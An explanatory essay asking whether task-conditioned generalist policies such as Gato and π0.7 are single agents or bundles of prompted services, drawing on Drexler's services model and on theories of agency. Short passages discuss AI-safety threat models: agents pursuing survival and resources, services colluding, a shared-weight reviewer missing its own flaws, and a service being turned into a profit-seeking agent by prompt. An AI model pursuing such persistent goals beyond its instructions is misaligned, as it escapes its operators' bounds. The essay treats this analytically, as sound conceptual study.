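# Are Task-Conditioned Generalist Policies Single Agents or Bundles of Prompted Services?

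## How one network is told which task to do

A task-conditioned generalist policy is a single neural network that performs many tasks and is told which one to do through one of its inputs. A user can switch it from stacking blocks to opening a drawer by showing it a demonstration or typing an instruction. DeepMind's Gato, published in 2022, is the best-known early example. Most current policies of this kind control robots from camera images and written instructions.

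Some writers on the future of AI regard a generalist policy as a single agent with many abilities. Others follow Eric Drexler, whose services model holds that advanced AI need not be a single agent with lasting goals and can be a collection of bounded services, each of which ends when it delivers the result of its task. On Drexler's view, a generalist policy could be a bundle of services that happen to share a network, with the prompt selecting one of them.

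The disagreement conflates two questions. One is whether the system's competence is one thing or many, and the other is whether anything in the system has a goal beyond the task it has just received. The answers depend a good deal on how these networks take in a task and what remains of it afterwards.

### Policies, episodes and the task input

A policy is a function from what a system has observed so far to its next action. Here the function is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that fix what the network computes. The usual notation appears in Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At time t the system has a history h, the sequence of its observations and actions up to now, and a task g. The policy gives a probability for each possible action a:

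π(a | h, g)

Real networks have room for only so much input, so h below means the part of the history that the network has in view.

For a long time, most work on learned control did not use g. Researchers trained a separate network for each game, often with the same architecture but with different weights, and chose a task by loading the weights for it. These networks are specialists, which are policies trained on one task or one domain. A generalist uses the same weights for many tasks, and its input specifies which one to do.

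A generalist policy and a bundle of specialists can both be written as π(a | h, g). For example, six hundred specialist policies with a switch that reads g and hands control to the right one would have this form, yet they would clearly be a bundle. Whether a given network is one competence or many therefore depends on what happens inside it and on whether learning one task changes its performance on others. The notation also doesn't guarantee that g affects the action, since a network can receive an instruction and compute the same action whatever the instruction was.

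An episode is one attempt at a task. It starts with a reset or a new instruction and ends in success, failure or a time limit. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes a navigation contest called PointNav, in which a simulated robot starts in a house it has no map of and receives target coordinates, such as five metres north and three metres west. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees, or declare itself done. The episode succeeds if the robot declares itself done within 0.2 metres of the target and within 500 steps. In Zhu's formulation, the task and the environment stay fixed during an episode and may both change before the next one.

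### Gato: games, robots and text as one sequence

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained Gato on as many kinds of data as they could collect, using the same method as language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, an integer that stands for a piece of text. The same method would apply to a game console or a robot arm if its data were also represented as tokens.

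A standard tokenizer splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000. Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. An Atari button press is a whole number below 1,024. For a continuous value such as a joint torque, the program scales it to between −1 and 1, assigns it to one of 1,024 bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin number so that it doesn't overlap with the text tokens. Each moment of an episode consists of observation tokens, a separator, and the tokens of the action that followed. The moments are joined in time order, so the whole episode becomes one long sequence of tokens.

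The network that processes the string is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with about 1.2 billion weights. Reed and colleagues held it to that size so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot. It takes 1,024 tokens at a time, and for each sequence training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here θ denotes the weights, s_l is the l-th token, p is the probability that the network assigned to that token given the ones before it, and the sum runs over the sequence. The factor m(l) is 1 if the token is text or part of an action, and 0 otherwise, so the network is penalized for mispredicting words and the demonstrator's next action, but not for mispredicting the next camera image.

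Gato therefore learns by imitation. The goal in Zhu's general formulation is to find the policy that collects the most reward, with a separate reward function for each task g, but Gato's loss contains no reward. The researchers used reward earlier, to choose the data, keeping episodes that scored at least 80 percent of the demonstrating agent's best sustained average.

Those demonstrators were mostly specialists. For each Atari game, Reed and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. They did much the same for simulated walking bodies and for Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. Exceptions included a hand-written bot that used hidden information to solve the instruction-following puzzles of BabyAI, and a single agent, trained jointly on 18 levels, that produced all the data from the 3D mazes of DeepMind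 Lab. Much of Gato therefore originated as separate experts whose behaviour one network learned to reproduce, but this history does not settle whether Gato is still a set of experts.

Gato's headline number is 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks and 8 datasets of text and images. It counts environments and datasets, not skills. The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to balance and move, is counted four times, once with exact physical measurements as input, once with pixels, and twice with randomised physics. These four versions make up 110 of the 596 control tasks. Another 38 are versions of three simulated bodies with some of their limbs missing, and 254 are levels of DeepMind Lab. Counting Gato's abilities requires deciding what makes two tasks different, and the researchers' table separates tasks by where the data came from.

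### A demonstration as the prompt

The observations are often enough to identify the task, since a screen of Pong looks different from a screen of Breakout. But when several tasks share the same robot arm, camera and controls, the network needs another sign of which task to do. A common solution is to give it a task number. Reed and colleagues instead gave it part of another episode of the same task.

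A quarter of Gato's training sequences began with a prompt, a stretch from a different episode produced by the same source agent on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, so in many domains they showed the finished state and served as a goal. The other half came from random points in the episode. In general, a prompt is any input that specifies which task a policy should do, such as a demonstration, a goal image or a sentence.

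At test time, the program starts the sequence with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration and appends the first observation from the environment. The network produces the tokens of an action one at a time, and the program decodes them into a button press or a set of torques. The environment responds, the program appends the new observation, and the cycle repeats.

In Gato, g is the beginning of the same string that holds h, not a separate input. The network infers its task from everything in its context window, including its own earlier actions. This allows a failure that Reed and colleagues call self-delusion. When several tasks share the same observations and controls, a few sampled actions that resemble the wrong task lead the network to infer that task and continue with it. A demonstration at the start of the string makes this less likely.

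Gato could not learn a new task from its prompt because its context window was too short. In its block-stacking benchmark, the robot has two cameras that each produce images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image is split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the images alone take 128 tokens per timestep. A window of 1,024 tokens therefore holds fewer than eight timesteps, which is less than half a second of a twenty-second attempt. The demonstration fills the whole window, so new observations soon push it out. Reed and colleagues added a memory mechanism at run time that carries over some information from tokens outside the window.

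In early trials, prompting Gato with demonstrations from new environments brought no significant improvement over running it with no prompt. Gato's developers instead taught it new tasks by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network so that its weights change. They held four tasks out of the original training and fine-tuned the network separately on each, using between one and 1,000 episodes of that task alone. The earlier training helped on some of the four tasks but not on others. Fine-tuning changes the function the network computes, while a prompt changes only the input to that function. For Gato as built, then, the prompt selected among tasks the network had already learned.

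This result may not hold for all such systems. Reed and colleagues mention the trials in one sentence, without numbers, and attribute the result to the memory limits of 2022 hardware. A network with a much longer context window might well learn a task from a demonstration.

*A Generalist Agent* reports in its appendix that the full context window made Gato too slow to control the physical robot, so the researchers cut the context to a length of 1. If that means a single moment, as seems natural, the context could not have included a demonstration, yet the robot still stacked blocks. All the stacking data in Gato's training showed the red block going onto the blue one, so seeing the blocks was enough to determine the task. When the researchers wanted blue on green, they collected 500 new demonstrations and fine-tuned the network.

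### Vision-language-action models

Robotics has since largely replaced the demonstration with a sentence. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. This is an active commercial field. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced the latest of Google DeepMind's VLAs in November 2026 as the company's most capable so far. The general design is now fairly standard, and a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence shows it in detail: π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe. (The π in the name is the company's and has nothing to do with the π of the formula.)

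π0.7 has two main parts. The larger is a vision-language model with about four billion weights, which Google had already trained on images and text before anyone connected it to a robot. Engineers call this part the backbone. It takes in up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and the text of the prompt. The smaller part, with 860 million weights, is the "action expert". It draws on the backbone's internal activations and computes movements from them.

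It does not compute one movement at a time. Each pass produces a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, which on a robot that takes 50 commands a second is one second of motion. The method is called flow matching, and *ScaleVLA* sets it out compactly. *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of pure random noise ε, and mixes them in some proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·A

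The action module receives the mixture, τ, and the backbone's output, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, when there is no demonstration, the module starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in a few steps (five in π0.7) until it produces a usable chunk. Demonstrators often handle the same situation in different ways, and the average of two good grasps may be a bad one. Starting from random noise lets the policy produce one of these ways of acting instead of an average.

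The robot carries out only part of each chunk. π0.7 executes 15 or 25 of its 50 actions and then computes a new chunk from new images. SmolVLA, a smaller model that *ELMO* (2026) uses as a baseline, executes 10 of 50. The program around the VLA supplies the instruction again on every pass, instead of the VLA receiving it once and remembering it. For SmolVLA, that would be several times a second if the robot runs at the same rate.

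Policies differ in how much history they take as input along with the instruction. The generic formula in *AdaVLA* (2026) uses none, mapping only the current images, the current joint state and the instruction to a chunk of actions. In the terms used above, h is just the latest observation. π0.7 can use up to six earlier frames per camera, one second apart.

Two other widely used VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, also have this two-part structure. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that the action module can be no better than the backbone at connecting words to objects, because it has access to the scene and the instruction only through the backbone. Some designs separate the two parts more than π0.7 does. The SmolVLA baseline in *ELMO* freezes the backbone and trains only the parts that handle robot states and actions, so the part that interprets the instruction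 has learned nothing from robots. Still, every task passes through the same two parts, so the network is divided by function, into interpreting and moving, rather than by task.

The prompt has grown too. In π0.7 it holds the overall task, the current subtask, the control mode, and optionally some subgoal images, which are pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds from now. It also specifies the episode's speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it contains a mistake. It includes these labels because Ai and colleagues trained the policy on bad episodes, including outright failures, as well as good ones. At run time the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. If the robot works with care, at least part of that care therefore comes from the prompt rather than the policy's character, since the same weights have also learned what quality 1 looks like.

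### A cup, a sink and the end of an episode

When someone asks a robot running π0.7 to put a cup in the sink, the program around the network writes a prompt containing the task in those words, a first subtask such as "pick up the cup", and settings for speed, quality and control mode. If the system uses subgoal images, an image generator then draws the gripper closed around the cup. The subtask comes either from a person or from a second network of the same architecture that works one level up. Google DeepMind similarly uses a separate model, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes as a higher-level control system.

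The first pass takes in the camera images and the prompt and outputs 50 actions. The arm carries out the first 25, which takes half a second, while the computer works on the next chunk (a pass takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one high-end graphics processor). If the cup slides a little when the gripper touches it, the old chunk doesn't account for the movement, but the next pass starts from images that show the cup in its new place. Once the gripper holds the cup, the subtask changes to something like "place the cup in the sink", and the image generator generates a new picture, as it does anyway every four seconds. In a twenty-second job, the network runs about forty times and receives the task as input each time.

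Then the cup is in the sink. In PointNav the policy itself declares that it is done. The run-time procedure that Ai and colleagues print has no such step. It loops over time without a stopping condition, so a person or a program has to end the attempt. What ends with it, and what does not, is easiest to see laid out:

| | Gato | π0.7 | After the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task input g | Tokens of a demonstration | Text, settings, optional subgoal images | Gone, unless someone supplies it again |
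| History h | Up to 1,024 tokens, plus the run-time memory | Current images and up to six earlier frames per camera | Gone |
| Weights θ | About 1.2 billion | About 5 billion | Unchanged |

If the next instruction is to wipe the counter, nothing in the policy's input refers to the cup any more, apart from what the cameras show. A cup in the sink will still affect what the robot does near the sink. A separate program can also keep notes and feed them into later prompts. More slowly, engineers can choose to train later models on recorded episodes, as Ai and colleagues did when they trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models at work.

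If we set aside those outside channels, only the policy's weights last from one episode to the next. So if the policy itself has a persistent goal, one it acts on without receiving it again, that goal must be in the weights. Training does leave lasting tendencies there. Ai and colleagues report that when a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on that data will often ignore the instruction and do the usual thing.

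## Drexler's services model applied to these policies

A policy that loses its task and its history at the end of every episode looks much like what Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls a service. He wrote the report partly in reply to a picture of advanced AI that Nick Bostrom had popularized, in which a highly capable system is a single agent that exists continuously and pursues its own goals in the world, perhaps rewriting itself to pursue them better. Drexler considered such agents possible but optional, since a growing collection of services could supply the same abilities.

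### Bounded results for a client

In Drexler's model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service typically delivers a bounded result with bounded time and resources. When a system acts for no client, Drexler thinks it makes more sense to talk about its goals than its services.

Drexler's model case is machine translation. A translation program takes in one string of text, returns another, and then stops. Translating well could require almost unlimited knowledge, because texts deal with chemistry, sport, history and people's motives. Drexler argues that a program could have more knowledge of all these subjects than any human and still only translate. If its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation on the text it is given, because any other computation would reduce efficiency without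 improving the translation.

Drexler also uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a very intelligent system can have a very small goal, such as finishing a one-page Portuguese translation. Bostrom also argued that agents with quite different final goals would tend to seek the same means, including their own survival and more resources. Drexler replies that those means are useful mainly for goals that reach into the indefinite future, and that a translation program would translate worse if it pursued them.

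Drexler advises looking at services, not implementations. The analyst starts with a behaviour, such as translating or stacking blocks, and asks what could produce it, rather than starting with a system and asking how it will behave. Software engineers already work this way when they define a component by its function and interface and leave the implementation to whoever builds it.

Generalist policies easily meet this description. A client gives an instruction for a bounded result, such as "Put the cup in the sink," and the episode ends. But a hired cook also delivers bounded results to clients, and a cook is a single agent. Calling something a service describes what the client gets but not what kind of thing provides it. To tell whether Drexler's model fits these policies in a stronger sense, we need his more specific claims about the providers.

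### Five assumptions about advanced AI

Drexler thinks people often tacitly model advanced AI on animals. They assume that a system will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the world. He points out that engineers can instead coordinate several components, train on pooled data, build and update a system from outside, start it on demand, and give it specific tasks.

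The table applies the five assumptions to Gato and π0.7. A "yes" means the assumption holds and the policy resembles an organism in that respect.

| Assumption | Gato | π0.7 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists as an individual | Mostly yes | Partly | One transformer handles all of Gato's tasks, from input to action. π0.7 joins a vision-language backbone to an action module, and a separate network may choose the subtasks |
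| Learns from its own experience | No | No | Gato learned from recordings of other agents. π0.7 learned from a pool of recorded episodes, some of them from earlier models |
| Develops by modifying itself | No | No | Engineers train the weights and then fix them. Running the policy leaves them unchanged |
| Exists continuously | No | No | A program starts the network on demand, and its task input and history go when the attempt ends |
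| Pursues goals in the world | No, by design | No, by design | Each policy acts on the task in its input, though training may leave lasting tendencies in the weights |

Drexler's account of learning fits these policies especially well. He contrasts a person, who learns mostly from their own experience, with a fleet of self-driving cars whose manufacturer trains one system on data from all the cars and sends the result back to each of them. If N vehicles contribute, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N as long, and each vehicle's share of the training cost is also 1/N. Gato goes further than the fleet, since it had acted in none of the roughly 63 million control episodes in its training data. Pooling also gives every copy of a policy the same habits, good and bad.

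The score for continuous existence depends partly on how people use the policy. A robot that puts away one cup and stops clearly scores "no". But π0.7 does not stop by itself, and someone could give it an open-ended instruction such as "keep the kitchen clean". The same network would then provide a service with no time limit except the one its operator set, though it would still see only the last few seconds.

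Anyone can check the first four rows by reading how engineers built and ran the system. The last row, whether the network pursues goals in the world, depends on what training put into its weights, and the design doesn't settle that. Gato was trained by imitation, without reward, which makes a goal of its own less likely but doesn't rule one out, since a network might predict goal-directed demonstrators by representing their goals. Ai and colleagues found that robot policies tend to ignore the instruction in a familiar scene and do the usual thing. That tendency is a lasting disposition of some kind, but it may be closer to a reflex than to a goal.

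Drexler also writes that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents. His table of biological assumptions describes tendencies in how people think about AI and was never meant as a pass-or-fail test, though formal measures of agency try to say more exactly how agent-like a system is. The scores on Drexler's table still show that the two policies look like organisms in one respect, being individuals, and that Gato does so more than π0.7.

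### Many services from one network

The policies depart from the 2019 report on that same point. Drexler expected services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from "substantially distinct computational systems", each of which would call on narrower ones. He found it implausible that training a single system by reinforcement learning was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, a pair of services much like Gato's. He pointed out that researchers had trouble getting skills to transfer even between similar games, and asked why anyone would expect an advantage from learning radically different tasks together.

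Three years later, Gato used one set of weights to hold conversations, caption images, play Atari games and move a robot arm. Taken literally, Drexler's expectation of distinct systems was wrong. It was less wrong about how such a system would be trained, since most of the demonstrators that Gato imitated were distinct systems of the kind he had predicted. Gato was also not the best provider of every service. Reed and colleagues report that the single-task agents behind its Atari data still outperformed it, and that its conversation was often superficial or factually wrong.

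Other parts of Drexler's report are much more favorable to broad networks. He addressed the apparent conflict between the services model and many researchers' desire to train AI on open-ended, human-like tasks by arguing that human-like skills don't entail human-like goals. Life goals, for example, do not simply emerge when a system applies curiosity and imitation to an endless range of bounded tasks. He also warned that flexible action in the physical world creates its own risks, from industrial competition to the battlefield, a warning that applies more to robots than to translators.

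Drexler describes a small generalist, a translation network with 278 million weights that Google researchers trained on 12 language pairs. Its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns regardless of language, which suggests that the network represented something like meaning independently of any one language. Since the same weights served every pair, the network must have received the choice of language as an input. Drexler treats all of this as one service, but whether it is one or 12 depends on how finely one counts, as with Gato's 604 tasks.

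Drexler pictures a "task space" in which similar tasks lie close together and each service is a tile covering a region. The system represents each request as a vector and uses distances between vectors to find a suitable service. A generalist policy such as Gato fits this picture as one very large tile. Drexler allowed for large tiles, but he expected diminishing returns from broadening a single system and thought many tiles together could cover the space anyway.

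Reed and colleagues made a similar map for Gato. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, averaged the network's activations halfway through its layers, and compressed the results to points on a plane. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and tasks from the same domain lay near each other. A task held out of training landed next to a related task. These clusters would probably appear whether or not the network contained a separate service for each task, because an Atari screen and a robot's camera image would produce different activations in almost any network.

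Drexler argued that broad competence comes from coordinating narrower competences, as it does in companies, and that building a complex task into one opaque system reproduces the division of labour inside it and makes it harder to see. His example was a translation network in which a managing component sends fragments of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. On this view, a single network may well be a bundle on the inside, so the services model is hard to refute by pointing to Gato. But the example shows only that such specialisation can happen, and the designers of that network had built in the separate experts and the manager.

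By 2023 Drexler had revised his own expectations. He acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation. One of his main arguments against building general agents had been the argument from complexity. He argued that a general agent must contain everything that a full range of services contains, including the means of developing new ones. Putting a boundary around all this and calling it an agent hides the complexity without reducing it, and squeezing it into one system makes the engineering harder for no clear gain. Language models weakened this argument by putting much of that complexity into one system without much trouble.

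Drexler judged that general models had weakened his argument significantly but not decisively. Developers still adapt these models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, and many products combine several models and tools. He thought that general ability makes specialisation easier and that the services model still described the field quite well. He had always meant the model partly as advice on what to build, which engineers can follow using general networks. But he also thought that general agents were easier to develop than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them.

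The revision weakens the safety case for generalist policies, because part of that case in 2019 rested on what a service would be unable to do. Drexler compared AI systems to vehicles: a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. In the same way, an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a car, because abilities that its task doesn't need use resources, and optimisation would remove them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a network trained on many kinds of task. When Gato stacks blocks, it uses the same weights that can also play Breakout and chat. Engineers can still limit its input and running time, but they have to impose those limits from outside.

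Services that share weights are also poor checks on one another. Drexler valued diversity because independent systems can criticise each other's proposals, and his argument that services would not readily collude also relies on diversity. If one network both proposes a plan and reviews it under a different prompt, it may miss the same problems both times.

### Competence and goals in a two-by-two table

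The unitary agent has both a single competence and a persistent goal. These properties can occur separately, and the table gives an example of each combination.

| | The goal ends with the task | The goal lasts across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **One competence** | A network that translates between many languages | A person |
| **Many competences** | A program that loads a different network for each Atari game | A company that buys translation, design and transport from others and pursues profit for decades |

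The company has lasting goals even though its competence is divided up. Drexler makes the same point when he writes that pursuing survival and resources would get in the way of a service but would be natural for organisations that use services. The translation network shows that joining competences doesn't create a goal. It learned 12 language pairs together and formed a common representation of meaning, but this gave it no goal to pursue between sentences.

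One network's ability to do hundreds of things shows competence, but it doesn't establish that the network has goals or is an agent in the full sense. A robot policy can keep nothing in its input after an episode and still apply a single, unified skill to the next task, so this lack of memory doesn't establish that it is only a bundle of services. People often make one of these inferences or the other.

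Gato and π0.7 belong in the left-hand column as far as their inputs and memory go. Which row they belong in is harder to say. The column also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a household runs π0.7 under an orchestrator, a program that chooses the next instruction and tracks progress, with the standing aim of keeping the house in order. The whole system then belongs in the right-hand column, even though the policy's weights are unchanged and it still acts on one instruction at a time.

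### Any set of specialists can be written as one policy

Testing a policy on the tasks it learned in training can't show which row it belongs in, however well it performs.

Suppose a laboratory has K specialists, one for each of K tasks. Specialist number k is a policy that depends only on the history h, and gives each action a the probability π_k(a | h). Let κ be a rule that reads the task input g and returns the number of a specialist, so that κ("open the drawer") might be 3. Now define

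π(a | h, g) = π_{κ(g)}(a | h)

A bundle of K specialists, with a rule that uses the task input g to select one, still counts as a task-conditioned policy. An engineer could even make it a single neural network with one set of weights, by placing the specialists side by side and adding a small component that reads g and blocks the output of all but one. The task input in this design only selects a specialist, which takes very little information. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of Gato's 604 tasks.

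The construction also works in reverse. Take any task-conditioned policy, however unified it is inside, and fix its task input at g_k. What is left depends only on h, so it is a specialist:

π_k(a | h) = π(a | h, g_k)

For a given set of tasks, any generalist behaves identically to some table of specialists, one per task, and any such table is matched by some generalist. Gato scored more than half as well as the expert on over 450 of its 604 tasks. A table of 604 specialists, each only as good as Gato at its own task, could have done the same.

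Reed and colleagues came close to carrying out the construction. They trained a separate expert on each of the 50 robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, recorded the experts as they learned, and then trained a single network of 79 million weights on all the recordings. It succeeded on 96.6 percent of attempts, averaged over the tasks. The success rate cannot show whether training merged the experts' skills or stored them more or less separately.

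The size of the network doesn't settle the matter either. It has about 1.6 million weights for each of the 50 tasks, and Gato has about two million per task, which might be enough for a small network that does one simple thing in a simulator. Still, training is unlikely to keep the tasks entirely separate. Each batch of Gato's training data mixed examples from all its domains, so the same weights were trained on many tasks at once, and detecting the edges of objects is useful in most of them. Some sharing is therefore likely, but this doesn't show how much.

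Better evidence would come from situations where a table and a unified competence should behave differently, such as a new task. A table has entries only for the tasks in training, so the best it can do with an unfamiliar instruction is to run the nearest specialist. A policy might have learned to pick up the red block and to push the blue block, but never have pushed the red one. If it pushes the red block when asked, it has combined parts of two tasks, which no single entry in the table would do. Reed and colleagues hoped for this kind of recombination, with language as the common ground between different robots and games. Success would rule out a table with one entry per task, but not a finer-grained bundle with separate parts for each verb and each object.

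Faster learning on a new task is also evidence if the generalist outperforms the nearest specialist when both get the same extra training. Learning faster than an untrained network isn't enough, because a specialist in a similar task would do that too.

Shared faults are another sign of shared machinery. If a policy uses the same machinery for every grasp and misjudges the distance to shiny objects, it should fumble spoons, taps and steel cups alike. Separately trained specialists should have different weaknesses, though they may share some because they learned from the same cameras or demonstrators. A researcher would therefore need to find that the generalist's failures overlap more across tasks than the specialists' failures do.

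The cleanest test is to train the policy further on one task and measure how its performance on the others changes. If each task had its own weights, as in a strict lookup table, the others would not change at all, so any change means that the tasks share weights. If performance on the other tasks gets worse, they may only be competing for space in the network, as unrelated services could. If training on cups also improves the grasping of jars, the two tasks depend on a common skill.

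These tests can give different answers for different pairs of tasks. A policy might use one visual system for everything but separate motor routines for pouring and wiping, which would make "one or many" a matter of degree. None of the tests shows whether a policy has lasting goals, because a policy could pass all of them and still do nothing beyond its instruction.

### The case for a single agent

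Reed and colleagues called their system a generalist agent, but little follows from the name, because in reinforcement learning anything that acts in an environment is an agent. Their argument for using one network is about competence. A network that accepts any data as a sequence can learn from far more data, and more varied data, than a specialist can, and nobody has to design a new network for each domain. They compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data. They also argue that, historically, general methods that use computing power well have tended to overtake specialised ones eventually.

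Their best evidence is the block-stacking experiment with new colours. After fine-tuning to stack blue on green, partly on simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It moved towards the blue block and occasionally set it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack.

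Gato's earlier training clearly helped, even though the test blocks had shapes that weren't in its training data. But the experiment doesn't show that the help came from a unified competence, because Gato's original data included about 400,000 successful stacks by the same type of arm, most of them simulated. A specialist trained only to stack red on blue might have adapted to the new colours just as well. We would need to compare Gato with such a specialist to learn whether training on the other 603 tasks contributed.

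*A Generalist Agent* also offers an analogy with the brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued in 1978 that all regions of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, process information in much the same way, whether they deal with sight, hearing or movement. Some people have concluded that a single algorithm might be enough for intelligence. Devices that help blind people by turning a camera's signal into touch also support this idea. But a single way of learning can still produce specialised abilities. Adult brains have regions that specialise in sight and others in movement, and an injury to one can leave the other largely intact. The analogy supports using one learning method for everything, which Drexler has no reason to dispute.

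Critics of Drexler's report dispute its claim that general agents offer no compelling value over a full set of services. They argue that an owner who wants to get rich would see plenty of value in an agent that can take on the open-ended task of making money with almost no supervision. In a conflict, they add, one system that keeps the whole situation in view should decide faster and more consistently than several that have to pass messages. They also object that Drexler shows only that a system of services need not behave like a single maximising agent, which doesn't imply that any particular system won't. Drexler concedes much of this, since he warns that combinations of services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

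These points and Gato's breadth make a stronger argument together than separately. If one network can follow almost any instruction, "run this business at a profit" is another instruction it could follow. Turning a service into an agent would once have been a large engineering project, but it might now take a sentence in a prompt. In the 2019 picture, the separation between systems offered some protection, because each one lacked most of the abilities an agent would need.

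Today's robot policies don't fit that argument very well. Someone could instruct π0.7 to run a household for a year, but the policy has only a few seconds of history, so it would have no record of what it did the day before. Another program would have to store the goal and divide it into subtasks. The point about speed is also less clear for robots than for strategists, because robot developers often already use a separate model to choose subtasks. In π0.7 the two models share an architecture, though, so a company that wanted to merge them might need little extra work.

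## What theories of agency say when the goal is an input

If someone told π0.7 to run a household for a year, the goal would still reach the network from outside on every forward pass. Whether such a system is an agent depends on the definition, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. Under some, a robot is an agent while it carries out an instruction, and under another, the agent is the process that trained the robot.

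### Predicting a system by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes him describing it as treating a system "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. The alternative is to predict its behaviour from physics, as we do for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

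A frozen policy passes Dennett's test whenever it works well. If we assume that a robot wants the cup in the sink, we can predict roughly where its arm will go, which nobody could do by working through five billion weights. The goal we assume comes from the prompt, so the agent is the weights together with the prompt, and a new prompt makes a new agent. We could also ascribe to the weights one standing goal of doing whatever the prompt names, but any good service follows instructions too.

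Dennett also described a design stance, in which we predict that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We can predict π0.7's behavior this way too. The design stance suits Drexler's outlook, since he thought rational-agent models encouraged people to picture AI systems as human-like. So Dennett's view allows us to call the prompted policy an agent but doesn't require us to.

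Orseau and colleagues left out the design stance and turned the choice between the other two into a calculation. They define a device as a mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent as something that optimises a function. Given an observed path, they compute M_d, the probability of those actions averaged over many possible devices, and M_g, the same average over many possible agents. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

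P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test used a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. Devices chose each move from what was in front of them and their own last move, while agents headed for one of the balloons. Each hypothesis was scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's path, so a lower score meant a better fit. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis scored 11.3 nats and the device hypothesis 18.2, so the agent hypothesis gave that path over 900 times the probability. When the system followed the walls, the device hypothesis fit much better. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the same moves as a desire to avoid walls. The test was somewhat unfair to agents here, since reaching a balloon was the only kind of goal it allowed them.

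Another of their paths is closer to the situation of a prompted policy. The system headed for the magenta balloon, changed course before reaching it, and went to the green one. A model of the system as an agent with one fixed goal explained this path worst, at 92 nats, compared with 64 for a device and 30 for an agent that could occasionally switch goals. A robot that gets a new instruction every minute would look like this to someone who couldn't hear the instructions. To someone who could, a single goal would explain the whole path, because Orseau and colleagues let the function that an agent optimises depend on everything it has received, including instructions.

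On this account, a system with frozen weights can still be an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well by mapping positions to moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of weights, while the description "it wants to win" is short. AlphaGo's network had the same goal in every game, but the short description of Gato must mention the prompt, so the agent is again the weights plus a prompt. A robot that ignores its instruction and does the usual thing in a familiar scene is more like the wall-follower.

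### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count something as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it, but the rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice with cheese on its right nine times out of ten. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise, so it should choose right, which gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a mouse that knew this would choose left.

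Whether a simpler system is an agent depends on whether we count the process that made it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat is an agent only together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, while the learned policy generally isn't, because it is frozen.

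For policies trained by imitation, such as π0.7 and Gato, the agent on Kenton's definition is the training process plus the people and programs that supply its data. Suppose a wiring fault makes π0.7's command to close the gripper open it instead. The frozen policy would go on sending the old command. It can correct for a cup that has slid, because its recordings showed cups in many positions, but it has never had to deal with a change in what its own commands do. Retraining on the same recordings wouldn't help, since an imitation loss penalises departures from the recorded actions whatever those actions would now achieve. The change would have to come from whoever supplies the demonstrations. A person operating the robot would soon notice that the gripper worked backwards, and the reinforcement-learning agents that produced most of Gato's data would have learned to act differently if their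 commands had had different effects.

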